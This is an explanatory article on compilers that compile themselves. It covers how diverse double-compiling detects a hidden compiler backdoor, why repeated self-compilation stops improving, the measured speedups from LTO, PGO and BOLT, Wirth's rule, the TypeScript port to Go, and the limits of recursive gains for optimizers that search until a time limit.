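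Thompson used the same principle to hide a back door in a compiler. Wheeler writes that nobody ever detected it, but the notes *Trusting Trust* report that colleagues detected it because the binary grew by one byte each time it compiled itself.

### Testing a binary for leftovers

A compiler that reproduces itself may still contain something that isn't in its source, because a leftover can reproduce itself too. To find such leftovers, Wheeler uses a second, unrelated compiler in a procedure called diverse double-compiling. Henry Spencer had suggested the idea in 1998, and Wheeler worked it out and gave the first public demonstration:

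1. The compiler under test compiles its own source. If the result differs from the compiler itself, the tester has to find out why before going on. The cause may be a timestamp or some other unintentional input.
2. The unrelated compiler translates the same source. The resulting binary contains different instructions, but it should compute the same translation.
3. This binary compiles the source once more. The result should be identical to the compiler under test.

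Steps 2 and 3 are the sequence from b0 to b2, with the unrelated compiler as b0. If everything is in order, both this sequence and the history of the compiler under test end at C(s). That compiler doesn't run in either step, so nothing hidden in its binary can get into the final file. The unrelated compiler may be very slow, and it may even contain a back door of its own, as long as the back door doesn't affect the result. But it must give every construct in the source the same meaning as the compiler under test does.

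Wheeler demonstrated the method on tcc, with GCC as the unrelated compiler. The files differed at first because of the unset bytes and the mistranslated comparison, but they were identical after he changed tcc's source to avoid both problems. Courant and colleagues applied the same method to OCaml, using their interpreter in place of an unrelated compiler.

In Thompson's example, the test would expose a compiler that used the code 12 if the unrelated compiler used 11. If both used 11, the test would succeed, even though the number is nowhere in the source. A match therefore shows that the binary contains nothing beyond the source as the other compiler translates it. Wheeler compares this result to a legal proof rather than a mathematical one. A tester can strengthen it by repeating the test with other compilers, preferably ones older than the compiler under test. The test can't detect mistakes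 or malicious code in the source itself, but people can look for these by reading it.

### What the fixed point contains

Self-compilation adds no new information to the compiler. Since b2 = C(s), anyone with the source and a correct compiler can produce b2, and s already describes every optimization that b2 performs. Compiling the compiler with itself applies these optimizations to one more program. A binary can also hold something that its current source lacks, such as Thompson's code 11, but a programmer had to put it there, and recompiling only copied it.

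A fixed point doesn't have to be the best possible compiler. None of the four steps requires a good optimizer, and a compiler with no optimizer stops changing at the same stage. Unpatched tcc even got slightly worse before it reached its fixed point, because its first binary emitted short instructions where the later ones emitted long ones. Chen and colleagues got a slightly faster copy of Clang by replacing LLVM's hand-tuned inlining rule with a new one, and recompiling with the old rule any number of times would not have produced that copy.

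## How large the single gain is

The proof that recompiling the same source soon changes nothing doesn't establish how large the initial gain is. If the older compiler is already good, self-compilation alone reduces compile time by only 1 or 2%, and can even increase it slightly. Stronger optimization settings and records of how the compiler behaves in real use reduce it far more, by up to a third in total. Developers often apply all of these in one series of builds, so people can easily mistake the combined reduction for the effect of self-compilation.

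The clearest measurements are the June 2025 SQLite timings in *PGO for cross compilation*. The maintainer of llvm-mingw, a set of Clang-based tools for making Windows programs, built every copy of Clang from the same 20.1.6 source but varied the compiler and the settings. Link-time optimization (LTO) lets a compiler optimize across source files, and a profile records which parts of a program run most often.

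| Compiler and settings that produced Clang 20 | Time to compile SQLite | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| GCC 13 | 20.5 seconds | |
| Clang 18 | 20.2 seconds | 1.6% |
| Clang 18 with LTO | 18.5 seconds | 10% |
| Clang 18 with a profile | 15.0 seconds | 27% |
| Clang 18 with LTO and a profile | 13.8 seconds | 33% |

The fastest copy saves 6.8 seconds. The change from GCC to Clang accounts for 0.3 seconds of this, LTO for 1.7 and the profile for 4.8.

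The original post calls the last result a 49% speedup, because a compiler that needs 13.8 seconds instead of 20.5 can do 49% more work in the same time. Compiler developers report gains either as speedups or as savings in time, and the same gain looks much larger as a speedup.

### Being compiled by itself

Clang 20 gained the 1.6% when Clang 18 built it instead of GCC 13. Clang 20 did not compile itself in this test, so the copy is a b1 whose b0 was an older release of the same compiler. A b2 might be slightly faster, but experience with Rust suggests that building with a newer release adds little. Rust's compiler uses LLVM to generate machine code, and in 2022 its developers began building their copy of LLVM with Clang 14 instead of Clang 13. *Speeding up the Rust compiler without changing its code* (kobzol, 2022) reports that this improved compile time little but reduced peak memory use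 by almost 5% on average.

With older compilers, the llvm-mingw tests gave the opposite order. Clang compiled SQLite in 19.7 seconds when built with GCC 11 and in 20.0 seconds when built with Clang 14. GCC and Clang both have mature optimizers, so replacing one with the other makes little difference.

The gain is larger when the older compiler is crude, like the one behind Courant and colleagues' factor of 2.2. GCC's own build includes a deliberately crude step, in which the older compiler by default builds stage 1 with no optimization. This lets people start from very old or unusual compilers, but it makes b1 slow. Toolybird (2021), in *speed up the build (a lot!)*, proposed that the Linux distribution Arch turn on optimization for stage 1. The main part of the build then took 32 minutes instead of 40, and the final binaries were identical, apart from those of GCC's Go compiler, which had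 a separate reproducibility problem. The faster b1 shortened the wait for b2 without improving b2 itself, as expected from the proof.

Self-compilation also speeds up only the parts of a compiler written in the language it compiles. IBM's Fortran H compiler for the System/360 computers was about half Fortran, and the online discussion *Newbie question* mentions as one advantage that its optimizations helped the compiler itself run faster. Those optimizations could speed up only the Fortran half. The same limit applies to Rust today, since its compiler uses LLVM, which it can't compile because LLVM is written in C++.

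### Stronger settings

By default, compilers translate a large program in separate pieces, which allows several processor cores to work at once. But the optimizer then can't, for instance, inline a function whose body is in another piece. Link-time optimization (LTO) removes this restriction by postponing part of the optimization until the linker combines the pieces. In the llvm-mingw tests, Clang built with LTO took 8% less time to compile code than an ordinary build of Clang.

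Rust's compiler consists of more than 50 packages, plus many outside libraries. In 2022 kobzol noticed that the project was building it with a weak form of link-time optimization (LTO) that works only within each package. Extending LTO across packages took one added line in the build system and made the compiler up to about 10% faster on real programs. A more thorough form took much longer to build and showed no obvious further benefit. The one-line change had drawbacks, such as depending on a particular linker, but the project was using LTO regularly by autumn 2022 (kobzol, 2023, *How to improve Rust compiler's CI in 2023*).

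An older experiment from the Linux Documentation Project (TLDP) found a larger gain. On a Pentium III, a GCC built with ordinary settings took an average of 762 seconds to compile the Linux kernel. A GCC built with stronger optimization and instructions specific to that processor took 571 seconds, 25% less. The faster copy had also gone through GCC's full bootstrap, a step not included in the build instructions for the slower one, so part of the difference may come from self-compilation.

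None of these settings requires a compiler to compile itself.

### Profiles from real runs

An optimizer often has to guess how a program will behave. If a function checks for an error, the optimizer would like to put the usual path first and move the error handling out of the way, but it can't always tell from the source which path is usual. Profile-guided optimization (PGO) replaces many of these guesses with measurements:

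1. The compiler builds the program with additional instructions that count how often each part runs.
2. The developers run this version on typical work and save the counts as a profile.
3. The compiler builds the program again, without the counters, and uses the profile to decide what to inline and how to arrange the code.

When the program is a compiler, the typical work is compiling other programs. LLVM's *How To Build Clang and LLVM with Profile-Guided Optimizations* recommends running Clang's tests and having Clang compile its own source. According to the guide, users have reported about 20% less compile time. Later results are similar. The LLVM project's Windows packages of Clang became about 22% faster with PGO, according to Phoronix's *LLVM Now Using PGO For Building x86_64 Windows Release Binaries*. llvm-mingw released its first version with PGO in August 2025. Grossman (2025), in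 *Update Clang on Windows*, quotes another developer's figures, in which one set of automated tests went from an hour and 20 minutes to about an hour with that release.

PGO speeds up only the parts of the compiler it is applied to. In 2020 the Rust project first tried it on LLVM alone. Rust Blog's *Exploring PGO for the Rust compiler* (2020) reports gains below 20%, with the largest in optimized builds, where most of the compiler's work happens in LLVM. Builds that only check a program for errors never call LLVM, so they gained nothing. Yang (2026), in a patch for a system that builds Linux for embedded devices, similarly warns that applying PGO to Clang without LLVM speeds up only the front end, which reads the source. With PGO on both the front end and LLVM, kobzol puts the possible gain for Rust at 10 to 20%.

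That gain is large by the standards of a mature compiler. *How to speed up the Rust compiler in December 2025* (nnethercote, 2025) reports that changes to the compiler's source shortened its average running time by about 3% in each of two periods in 2025, while moving the measurements to a new machine shortened it by about 20%.

Compilers seem to benefit more from profiles than many other programs. In *Empirical Observations About Profile-Guided Optimizations for Mainstream C/C++ Compilers*, Pal and Kulkarni (2026) tested 27 small programs of the kind found in embedded devices, each with 20 inputs. Even with the best combination of profile and input, PGO saved only 8% on average with GCC and 4% with Clang. With an unsuitable profile, some programs ran up to 14% slower than without PGO.

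*Building a Host-Tuned GCC to Make GCC Compile Faster* (peter0x44, May 2026) describes building GCC 16.1 with a higher optimization level, LTO, profiles, and instructions specific to the author's laptop. The tuned compiler compiled GCC in 163 seconds instead of 215, a saving of 24%. Because the test changed everything at once, it doesn't show how much each change contributed. Building the tuned compiler took 72 minutes, so at 52 seconds saved each time, it would have to compile GCC about 83 times to recover that time.

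### Rearranging the finished binary

A processor keeps recently used instructions in a small, fast memory called the instruction cache. Clang's binary is far too large to fit, so the processor often waits for instructions from slower memory. BOLT, a tool first developed at Facebook as a research project, reduces these waits by rearranging a finished binary. It records how the binary runs, then puts the most used pieces of machine code close together.

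LLVM's *Optimizing Clang* measures the gain on Clang 7, an old version, by timing each copy as it built Clang on a 48-core machine.

| Copy of Clang 7 | Time to build Clang |
|---|---|
| Ordinary build | 253 seconds |
| With LTO and PGO | 203 seconds |
| With LTO, PGO and BOLT | 180 seconds |

The last copy executed almost exactly as many instructions as the one before it, but cache misses fell from 22 to 15 per thousand instructions. When LLVM's developers applied BOLT to the ordinary build instead, it saved more than 50 seconds, about as much as LTO and PGO together. After LTO and PGO, it saved only 23 seconds, because PGO had already improved the code's layout. Adding up the tools' separate gains would therefore overstate their combined gain.

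*BOLT'ed Clang* (Yakubova and Meijer, 2025), presented at the EuroLLVM conference, reports newer results for 64-bit Arm processors. The optimized Clang 20 was 27% faster than a standard build. Yakubova and Meijer describe it as using LTO and PGO as well as BOLT, so BOLT alone probably doesn't account for the 27%. An earlier version of the optimized compiler had taken 4% longer than the standard build to compile SQLite. They suspected this was because the training code was modern C++, whereas SQLite is written in C. With Clang 20, SQLite compiled 20% faster.

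The gain for Rust was smaller. kobzol applied BOLT to the LLVM half of the compiler, which cut the processor cycles needed to compile real programs by up to 5%. The work took most of 2022 because the version that recorded the profile crashed at random until a new release of LLVM fixed the problem. BOLT also added 15 to 20 minutes to a build that already took about an hour and a half and compiled LLVM three times.

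### Why a second profile adds little

PGO may seem to offer a way around the fixed point. The proof assumes that output depends only on the source, but with PGO it also depends on the profile. A compiler built with a profile is faster, and developers could profile that compiler to build a still faster one, and so on.

The trouble with this idea is that a profile counts events, and the number of events doesn't depend on how fast the binary runs. Suppose a compiler calls a certain function once for every loop in the program it is compiling. If the program has 1,000 loops, the count is 1,000, whether the compiler takes a minute or a second. Write w for the work that the compiler does while the developers record the profile, N(s, w) for the resulting counts, and C(s, q) for the binary that the compiler produces from source s with profile q. The first round gives

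q1 = N(s, w), and the binary C(s, q1).

Since the new binary computes the same thing as the old one, running it on the same work gives

q2 = N(s, w) = q1, and the binary C(s, q2) = C(s, q1).

The second profile and binary are identical to the first ones. This version of the argument assumes that the profile's counts are exact and refer to places in the source. In some kinds of profile, the counts refer instead to a form of the program that the compiler has partly processed, so they also depend on what the compiler did.

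The llvm-mingw tests include builds of Clang made with a profile from a different operating system or a different version of the compiler. The table gives the time saved relative to a Clang-built copy without a profile.

| Origin of the profile | Counts tied to the source | Counts tied to the processed form |
|---|---|---|
| Same system and compiler | 22% | 26% |
| Recorded on Linux, used for a Windows build | 20% | 14% |
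| Recorded with Clang 14, used by Clang 20 | 23% | 11% |

Counts tied to the source code kept nearly all their benefit when the binary was quite different. Counts tied to the processed form of the code worked better in a matching build but lost about half their benefit in other builds, probably because many of them no longer matched the code.

Google has profiled already optimized programs on a large scale. Its AutoFDO system takes brief samples from programs running in its data centres and uses them to build the next release. It converts each sample to a function name and a line within that function, so that profiles remain usable when the compiler changes (Chen, Li and Moseley, 2016, *AutoFDO*). New profiles arrive every week, many from binaries that AutoFDO has already optimized. The programs run about 10% faster on average than they would without AutoFDO. Chen, Li and Moseley describe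 the result of repeated rounds as "stable performance" and did not find a further 10% gain with each new profile.

This is still indirect evidence, because the source of Google's programs changes between releases. No published test appears to time several rounds of PGO or BOLT on one compiler with the same source and the same work. In *Can the binary optimized by Autofdo and bolt be iteratively optimized?*, a developer reports that AutoFDO and BOLT could each reuse a profile from a binary it had already optimized, but that BOLT rejected the profile as out of date when the two tools were combined. The post gives no timings.

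A second profile can help if it contains a different kind of information. Suppose two parts of a program call the same function 1,000 times each, and a condition inside it is always true for the first caller and always false for the second. An ordinary profile may record only that the condition is true half the time. Once the compiler has inlined the function in both places, a new profile can count each copy separately. LLVM offers this as context-sensitive PGO, which needs an additional build and run. Arm's *Optimize AArch64 code with LLVM link-time optimization and profile-guided optimization* warns that it doesn't improve every program. kobzol got mixed results with Rust and dropped it. One participant in the Clang developers' discussion *Speedup of clang build with PGO and BOLT on AArch64* saw no large speedup from it either. BOLT also uses new information, because it works from a profile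 of the final arrangement of the machine code. aaupov (2023) notes that context-sensitive PGO should in theory leave nothing for BOLT to improve, but in practice it leaves some.

New training material can also add information, though usually not much if the first selection was good. Yakubova and Meijer added a collection of mostly C programs to BOLT's training. Clang 19, whose training had lacked such code, gained another 6%, while Clang 20 gained less than 2%. In LLVM's older example, the BOLT-optimized Clang built the database MySQL in 126.1 seconds after training on Clang's source, and in 124.7 seconds after developers added a profile from building MySQL.

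Pal and Kulkarni's experiments suggest why even quite different profiles often lead to the same result. They gave each compiler 21 profiles per program, one for each of the 20 inputs and one that combined them. Functions without branches never varied, and Clang produced at most two versions of 88% of the rest. Even when a program ran on the same input that had supplied its profile, another profile gave a faster binary in about half the cases, by around 3% on average.

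## Why each further gain needs new source code

Recompiling the same source stops helping after b2, and a second profile adds little to the first, yet compilers have kept improving for decades because their developers change the source. A self-hosting compiler can therefore go through two different loops. If nobody touches the source, the sequence is

s → b1 → b2 → b2 → b2 …

If somebody improves the source between builds, it is

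s → b2, then s′ → b2′, then s″ → b2″ …

Here s′ and s″ are the revised sources, and b2′ and b2″ are the finished binaries built from them. Each revision starts a new sequence with its own fixed point. This can continue as long as a programmer supplies better source, or a language model does, as with Chen and colleagues' inlining rules.

A revision can also make the compiler slower, as in the earlier example with 30% more work.

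### Wirth's rule

Niklaus Wirth, the creator of the language Pascal, judged a compiler by how fast it compiled itself, according to Franz's *Oberon*, a memoir of Wirth's later language and operating system of the same name. Wirth kept an optimization only if it sped up the compiler enough to make up for the time it added. Franz, who joined the Oberon group as a graduate student, doesn't know where the rule came from but thinks Wirth may have invented it.

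The earlier formula for b2's compile time turns this rule into a test. Here c stands for the fraction of work that an optimization adds, and g for the fraction of running time that it removes:

new compile time ÷ old compile time = (1 + c)(1 − g),

and Wirth would keep the optimization if the result is below 1. In the example where the compile times were 100, 110, 88 and 88 seconds, c was 0.10 and g was 0.20, so the product is 0.88 and the optimization stays. Developers who apply the rule have to time b2. The 110 seconds that b1 took would have made the same optimization look like a loss.

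Because the test program is the compiler itself, the added work also includes translating the optimization's own source code. If the new code lengthens the source by 2% and adds 8% to the work on each line, c is about 0.10.

With c = 0.30 and g = 0.20, the product is 1.04, so Wirth would discard the optimization, although it would have made other programs take 20% less time to run. A program that used to compile in 100 seconds would now take 104, and its user would recover the extra four seconds after doing what used to be 20 seconds of running. Discarding the optimization is right for a student who compiles an exercise and runs it for a moment, but wrong for someone who compiles a simulation once and runs it all night.

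The rule also assumes that a compiler is a typical program. Compilers spend most of their time reading text, looking up names and following references from one piece of data to another, and they do little arithmetic with fractions. An optimization that greatly speeds up such arithmetic may therefore have a g close to zero when tested on the compiler, and almost any increase in compile time would then outweigh it.

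Franz writes that Wirth's Oberon compilers compiled programs several orders of magnitude faster than the compilers recommended by the computers' manufacturers, and that on several machines they also produced faster code. On the newer processors of the time, however, the manufacturers' compilers produced better code. Franz attributes this mainly to register allocation, the choice of which values to keep in the processor's few fastest storage locations. Wirth's compilers used a quicker but less thorough method for this than their competitors did.

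Another team adopted the same rule in the 1980s for Chez Scheme, a Scheme compiler. Programmers used it interactively, so they noticed any delay. Dybvig recalls in *The Development of Chez Scheme* that the optimizations in the second version, released in 1987, more than made up for the work they added. The rule excluded several others, including an early attempt at an optimizer that worked directly on the source. Dybvig's team later considered the thorough method of register allocation too, but decided that it could take too long for an interactive compiler and would do little for procedure calls, on which Scheme programs rely heavily. They designed a faster method instead.

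### Throwing out the sorted tree

Wirth applied his standard to old code as well as to new optimizations. The original Oberon compiler kept its symbol table, the record of the names a program declares, in an alphabetically sorted tree so that it could find names quickly. A separate list kept the order in which the program declared them. Wirth later decided that a typical scope, the part of a program where a given set of names is valid, contained too few names to justify the tree.

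This is plausible because a tree saves very little in a small scope, and the compiler has to build one for every scope in addition to the list, which it needs anyway. Finding one of seven names takes four comparisons on average in a list and about 2.4 in a well-balanced tree. With 1,000 names, the averages are about 500 and 9.

Franz remembers that the doctoral students were horrified. The tree had taken time to write, and it was elegant and worked. But the compiler with only the list was smaller and faster than its predecessor.

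Recompiling would never have led to this change. An optimizer can speed up the instructions that search a tree, but it doesn't replace one data structure with another, and it has no information about how many names people usually declare. Wirth had to think of trying a list before he could time the compiler and confirm that the list was better.

### Optimizations that cost less than nothing

The same reasoning applies to a compiler's size. In a 2024 message that Paul W. quotes on a Unix history mailing list, Douglas McIlroy writes that when Dennis Ritchie added an optimization to his C compiler, the source grew but the binary "might even shrink", because the compiler applied the optimization to itself. McIlroy gives no measurements, but if, for example, the source grew by 2% and the optimization made all machine code 5% smaller, the new binary would be 1.02 × 0.95, or about 0.97, times the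 size of the old one.

An optimization can also save compile time without any self-compilation. Compilers work in phases, each passing a partly processed form of the program to the next. If an early phase removes unnecessary instructions, the later phases have less to read. Johnson (1999), in a message to the online forum comp.compilers, recalls talks in which the computer scientist Bill Wulf spoke of an optimizer running in "negative time". Wulf's compiler project had many phases, which exchanged the program as text. Converting it to text and back was so slow that compile time depended directly on the size of the file.

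This makes c negative in the formula, so the optimization passes Wirth's test even if it doesn't improve the compiler's own machine code. The stage 1 compiler is also already faster than the old one, because it does less work. With c = −0.05 and g = 0.20, the compile times for the old compiler, b1, b2 and b3 would be 100, 95, 76 and 76 seconds.

### Removing a wasted round from LLVM

Franz contrasts Wirth's approach with most compiler research of the time, which accepted larger and slower compilers in return for better output. Ertl (2018) gives some self-compilation times from memory in another message to comp.compilers. Wirth said in a 1992 lecture that the Oberon compiler compiled itself in about six seconds, compared with about 20 minutes for a C++ compiler. Ertl's own recent builds of GCC had taken several hours, for three stages and several languages. When he rebuilt GCC 2.7, a version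 from the 1990s, in 2015, it took only a few minutes.

These figures show that decades of new source can make a compiler slower to build as well as better at optimizing. They don't compare the compilers' speed on equal work, because a C++ compiler has a much larger language to translate, and a newer GCC has far more source to compile than an old one.

LLVM's developers continuously work to counter this trend. Compile time is spread across hundreds of steps, so most changes make a difference of only about 0.1%, according to Red Hat, a software company that employs one of the developers. LLVM 18 brought an unusually large gain of about 4%, which the developers had spent three years preparing.

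The gain came from InstCombine, usually the slowest step in LLVM's optimizer. It replaces short sequences of instructions with better ones. For instance, it can replace a test of whether x + y equals y with a test of whether x is zero. One replacement often makes another possible, so InstCombine keeps a list of instructions to examine and adds any that a replacement affects. When the list is empty, there should be nothing left to improve.

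Some replacements failed to add the right instructions to the list or added them in the wrong order. As a safeguard, InstCombine repeated the whole process until a complete round changed nothing. Like stage 3 of the GCC build, this last round normally only confirmed that the work was finished. On LLVM's collection of test programs, 22.3% of runs included such a useless round, and only 0.04% needed an additional round to finish.

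The developers had to fix dozens of faults in how InstCombine managed its list before they could drop the safeguard. For example, when a replacement created three instructions, InstCombine used to examine the last one first, even though it might depend on the other two. Since LLVM 18, InstCombine has done one round in normal use. The developers' tests still run a second round and check that it changes nothing, to catch new faults.

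Self-compilation could not have produced this gain either, because the change affects LLVM's output. Without the additional round, InstCombine leaves a few programs slightly less optimized, at least until one of its later runs on the same program makes the missed improvements. The developers accepted this to save 4% of compile time, but an optimizer compiling LLVM could not make the same change, because it must preserve LLVM's behaviour.

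The 4% gain won't last without further work. Developers add new replacements to InstCombine almost every day, and each makes compiling slightly slower, so part of the work on compile time only offsets other changes to the source.

### Giving up self-hosting for speed

Microsoft achieved a much larger gain by porting the TypeScript compiler to Go, which required the team to stop writing the compiler in TypeScript. Microsoft's *A 10x Faster TypeScript* (2025), which announced the project, reports that an early version checked the 1.5 million lines of VS Code in 7.5 seconds, compared with 77.8 for the old compiler. Microsoft released the finished compiler on 8 July 2026 and says full builds are typically 8 to 12 times as fast. Individual projects may gain less. *TypeScript 7 vs 6* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports that type-checking became 2.9 to 5.1 times as fast in a test on a real project.

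The old compiler had compiled itself for years, but this had never made it faster. Its lead architect, Anders Hejlsberg, was asked in The Peterman Post's *Creator of TypeScript* whether the compiler optimizes programs, and he answered "very little". It mainly checks types and then removes the type annotations. When it compiled its own source, g was therefore close to zero, and even the first round of self-compilation could hardly speed it up. Its speed depended on the JavaScript engine, the program that executes JavaScript.

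Hejlsberg estimates that JavaScript takes two to three times as long as native machine code for heavy computation. JavaScript also prevents a compiler from making good use of several processor cores, because parts of a program that run in parallel can't easily share complex data, such as the structures a type checker builds. They have to convert the data to text and send each other copies. In GitHub's *TypeScript’s rise in the AI era* (2025), Hejlsberg says that giving up self-hosting was painful, but "we knew we couldn't squeeze any more performance out of it".

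He attributes half of the tenfold gain to native code and half to parallel work on shared data. Reilly and Claymore, in *TypeScript is going Go*, give a factor of about 3.5 for native code, which leaves a factor of about 2.9 for the rest. The native-code gain comes from an optimizing compiler for Go, and the team could get it only by translating at least half a million lines into a language that such a compiler accepts.

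The team began by writing the new compiler's scanner and parser, the parts that read the source, by hand. This convinced them that a tenfold speedup was possible. For the rest, they wrote a tool that turned TypeScript into Go line by line. Its output had the right grammar but didn't compile because it used types in ways that Go doesn't allow, so the team had to redo the data structures. They kept the old algorithms throughout because users depend on getting the same error messages.

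The port has drawbacks. While the compiler was written in TypeScript, its developers used their own product every day and noticed at once when something was wrong or slow. Reilly and Claymore expect the team to get less of this experience, although they think the language's many users will make up for it. Self-hosting also let the compiler run wherever JavaScript runs, including in web browsers, and the team is now restoring some of that ability. Rosenwasser (2026) presented the latest version on 4 December in *Announcing TypeScript 7.1 RC*. It includes an experimental package that makes it easier to run the compiler in a browser.

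Further changes to its source code continue to make the new compiler faster. *Announcing TypeScript 7.1 Beta* (Rosenwasser, 2026) describes version 7.1 as faster and less memory-intensive than 7.0, and the December version improves on the beta in both respects.

### How much a faster compiler helps its own developers

A faster compiler might help its developers write the source code for the next improvement sooner, so each gain could speed up later ones somewhat. The size of this effect depends on how much of their time the developers spend waiting for the compiler.

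Suppose that waiting takes up 10% of their work, and the compiler becomes 1.25 times as fast. A job that used to take 100 hours included 10 hours of waiting, which now takes 8. The whole job takes 98 hours, so the developers work about 2% faster. In general, if waiting takes a fraction f of the time and the compiler becomes a times as fast, the work speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ a).

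With f = 0.10, a compiler ten times as fast speeds up the work by about 10%. Even a compiler that took no time would speed it up by only 11%, because the other 90 of every 100 hours go into thinking, writing, testing and discussion.

The gains from single improvements are smaller still. A full build takes the LLVM developer at Red Hat about 15 minutes on a 16-core machine. If the InstCombine change shortened that build by 4%, it would save 36 seconds. Somebody who ran five full builds in an eight-hour day would save three minutes, or 0.6% of the day, and only if they did nothing else while each build ran.

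This calculation may underestimate the benefit because it assumes that people work the same way as before. GitHub's *7 learnings from Anders Hejlsberg* argues that quick feedback changes what developers do. They try more ideas, reorganize code with more confidence and catch mistakes while they still remember what they just wrote. With slow tools, teams invent workarounds that also take time. Nobody in these accounts has measured how much this adds. But developers often do something else while a build runs, so part of the waiting time isn't lost.

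Suppose, generously, that a team makes its compiler 25% faster in one year and that progress is proportional to the work it puts in. If the faster compiler lets the team get 2% more done the following year, its second speedup is 25.5% instead of 25%. The team would have made almost all of that second gain without the first, and it still has to find as many good ideas as before.

In TypeScript's case, even this small effect now mostly benefits people other than its maintainers. The compiler is about ten times as fast as it used to be, but its maintainers now write mainly in Go, so they wait for the Go compiler when they rebuild it.

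## The exception: an optimizer that works until its time runs out

Recompiling stops helping after b2 because b2 makes the same choices as b1, only faster. This changes if the optimizer keeps searching for faster machine code until a time limit, such as ten minutes. A faster copy tries more possibilities in the same ten minutes, so it may find better code. If it is compiling the compiler itself, the result may be a copy that is faster still. Yudkowsky raised this exception to his own argument in 2008, though he doubted that it would gain much.

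The proof assumes that a compiler's output depends only on the source it receives. With a time limit, the output also depends on how much searching the compiler gets through. Write v for a binary's speed, meaning how much searching it does per second compared with b1, and C(s, v) for the file that a binary of speed v produces from the source s. If b2 is 20% faster than b1, then

b2 = C(s, 1), but b3 = C(s, 1.2),

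and these can be different files. The other two assumptions still hold, since nobody edits s and every optimization preserves the program's behaviour.

Such a compiler still takes its full ten minutes when it becomes faster, but it uses the extra speed to improve the quality of its output, which ordinary self-compilation cannot do. However, its builds are no longer reproducible. It gets through less searching on a busy computer than on an idle one, so the same source can produce different binaries on the same machine.

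A limit on the number of attempts has neither effect. An optimizer that stops after 10,000 attempts makes the same 10,000 attempts at any speed, so the fixed-point proof still applies.

### A gain that feeds on itself

In Yudkowsky's example, b1 finds improvements that make the next binary, b2, 20% faster, so b2 can do 20% more searching in the same time. If 20% more searching finds 20% more improvement, b2 finds a speedup of 24%, and b3 is 1.24 times as fast as b1. Because b2 translates the original source again, it has to find b1's improvements along with the new ones, so the speedups don't multiply to 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. By the same reasoning, b4 is 1.248 times as fast as b1, and later binaries approach 1.25 times.

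Write v(n) for the speed after n rounds of self-compilation, so that v(0) = 1 is the speed of b1. The rule is then

v(n+1) = 1 + k · v(n), with k = 0.2.

The 1 is the compiler's speed without the search, and k · v(n) is what the search adds. The feedback coefficient, k, is the further improvement that one unit of improvement makes possible in the next round. Here the first gain of 0.2 leads to a second of 0.04 and a third of 0.008.

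Applying the rule repeatedly gives

v(n) = 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ.

If k is below 1, the terms shrink fast enough for the sum to approach a limit. At the limit, another round changes nothing, so v = 1 + k · v, which gives v = 1/(1 − k). For k = 0.2, v is 1.25.

| k | After 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 10 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.20 | 1.24 | 1.248 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 2.00 | 2 |
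| 0.9 | 1.90 | 2.71 | 3.44 | 6.86 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 2.10 | 3.31 | 4.64 | 18.5 | none |

With k = 0.9 the compiler approaches ten times its original speed, but it needs 43 rounds to come within 1% of that, or about seven hours at ten minutes a round. With k = 1.1 each gain is larger than the one before, and after 50 rounds the formula gives a speed of about 1,280. With k = 1 the speed grows by 1 every round, also without limit.

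The first gain and k are both 0.2 in Yudkowsky's example, but they can differ. If the first round gains g, all the rounds together gain g/(1 − k). An optimizer could double the compiler's speed in the first round and still have a k close to zero, if that round found nearly all the improvements it could make.

### When searching longer finds less

Yudkowsky called it unrealistic to assume that twice the searching finds twice the improvement. An optimizer usually finds the easy improvements first, so each further minute tends to find less. Suppose instead that a compiler of speed v produces a binary of speed

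f(v) = 1.2 + 0.1 · ln(v),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The first round still gives 1.2, but each doubling of the search now adds only about 0.07. The speeds are 1.2, 1.2182, 1.2197 and 1.2199, and they settle near 1.22. Nearly the whole gain comes in the first round, as it does without a time limit.

The same reasoning works for any curve f, as long as more searching never makes the result worse. The speed can stop changing only where f(v) = v, meaning that the compiler produces a copy exactly as fast as itself. Near such a point, each round multiplies the remaining distance by roughly the slope of the curve, so the speed settles there if the slope is below 1. In the logarithmic example, the slope at 1.22 is about 0.08, so each round removes more than 90% of the remaining distance.

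For a curve, this slope takes the place of k, and it can change as the speed changes. With f(v) = 1.2 + 3 · ln(v), for example, k starts at 3. The gains grow at first, giving speeds of 1.2, 1.7, 2.9 and 4.4. But the slope of this curve is 3/v, so it falls below 1 once the speed passes 3, and the loop settles at about 7.1. Logarithmic returns always lead to a limit, however steeply they begin. To keep getting faster, the compiler would need a curve whose slope stays at 1 or above.

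### What superoptimizers find when they search longer

An ordinary optimizer applies transformations that its programmers have listed, while a superoptimizer searches possible programs for the best one that does the same job as the original. Superoptimizer results therefore give some idea of how the programs found by a real search improve as the search runs longer.

Massalin, in *Superoptimizer*, introduced the idea in 1987. The program tried every sequence of one machine instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on, until it found one that behaved like the original. One of its tasks was a function that returns −1 for a negative number, 0 for zero and 1 for a positive number. A C compiler needed nine instructions for this and clever programmers could manage with six, but the superoptimizer found a version with four. On Intel processors three are enough, as Cox (2008), in *Superoptimizer*,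 shows:

```
cwd
neg ax
adc dx, dx
```

The number starts in a storage location called ax, and the answer ends up in another called dx. The first instruction sets dx to −1 if the number is negative and to 0 otherwise. The second reverses the number's sign and sets a one-bit flag to 0 if the number was zero and to 1 otherwise. The third doubles dx and adds the flag. A negative number gives −2 + 1 = −1, zero gives 0 + 0 = 0, and a positive number gives 0 + 1 = 1.

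The number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. If each instruction can take 100 forms, there are 10,000 sequences of two instructions and a million of three, so each additional instruction requires 100 times as much searching. Doubling the search time extends the length an optimizer can cover by log 2 / log 100, or about 0.15 of an instruction. An optimizer that had time to check every sequence of one length would, with twice the time, also check only about 1% of the sequences one instruction longer. A compiler that became 20% faster would extend its search by 0.04 of an instruction and would almost always find the same sequences as before.

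Massalin's first version tested about 40 programs per second and got as far as programs three instructions long. Running each candidate on a few well-chosen inputs raised the speed to 50,000 per second, and the search then reached 12 instructions in several hours. Even with only ten choices for each instruction, testing 1,250 times as fast would account for about three of the nine additional instructions. Much of the rest must have come from narrowing the search. The program skipped sequences that a shorter one could replace. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) reports that it also used only 10 to 15 kinds of instruction.

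Later exhaustive searches ran into the same difficulty. In *Scaling up Superoptimization*, Phothilimthana, Thakur and colleagues (2016) found that existing methods could produce at most three instructions for ARM processors within an hour. Their own method was about 11 times as fast on average, but it could produce no more than five. An ARM instruction has 400 to 1,000 variations, so running the old search 11 times as fast would have added at most 0.4 of an instruction.

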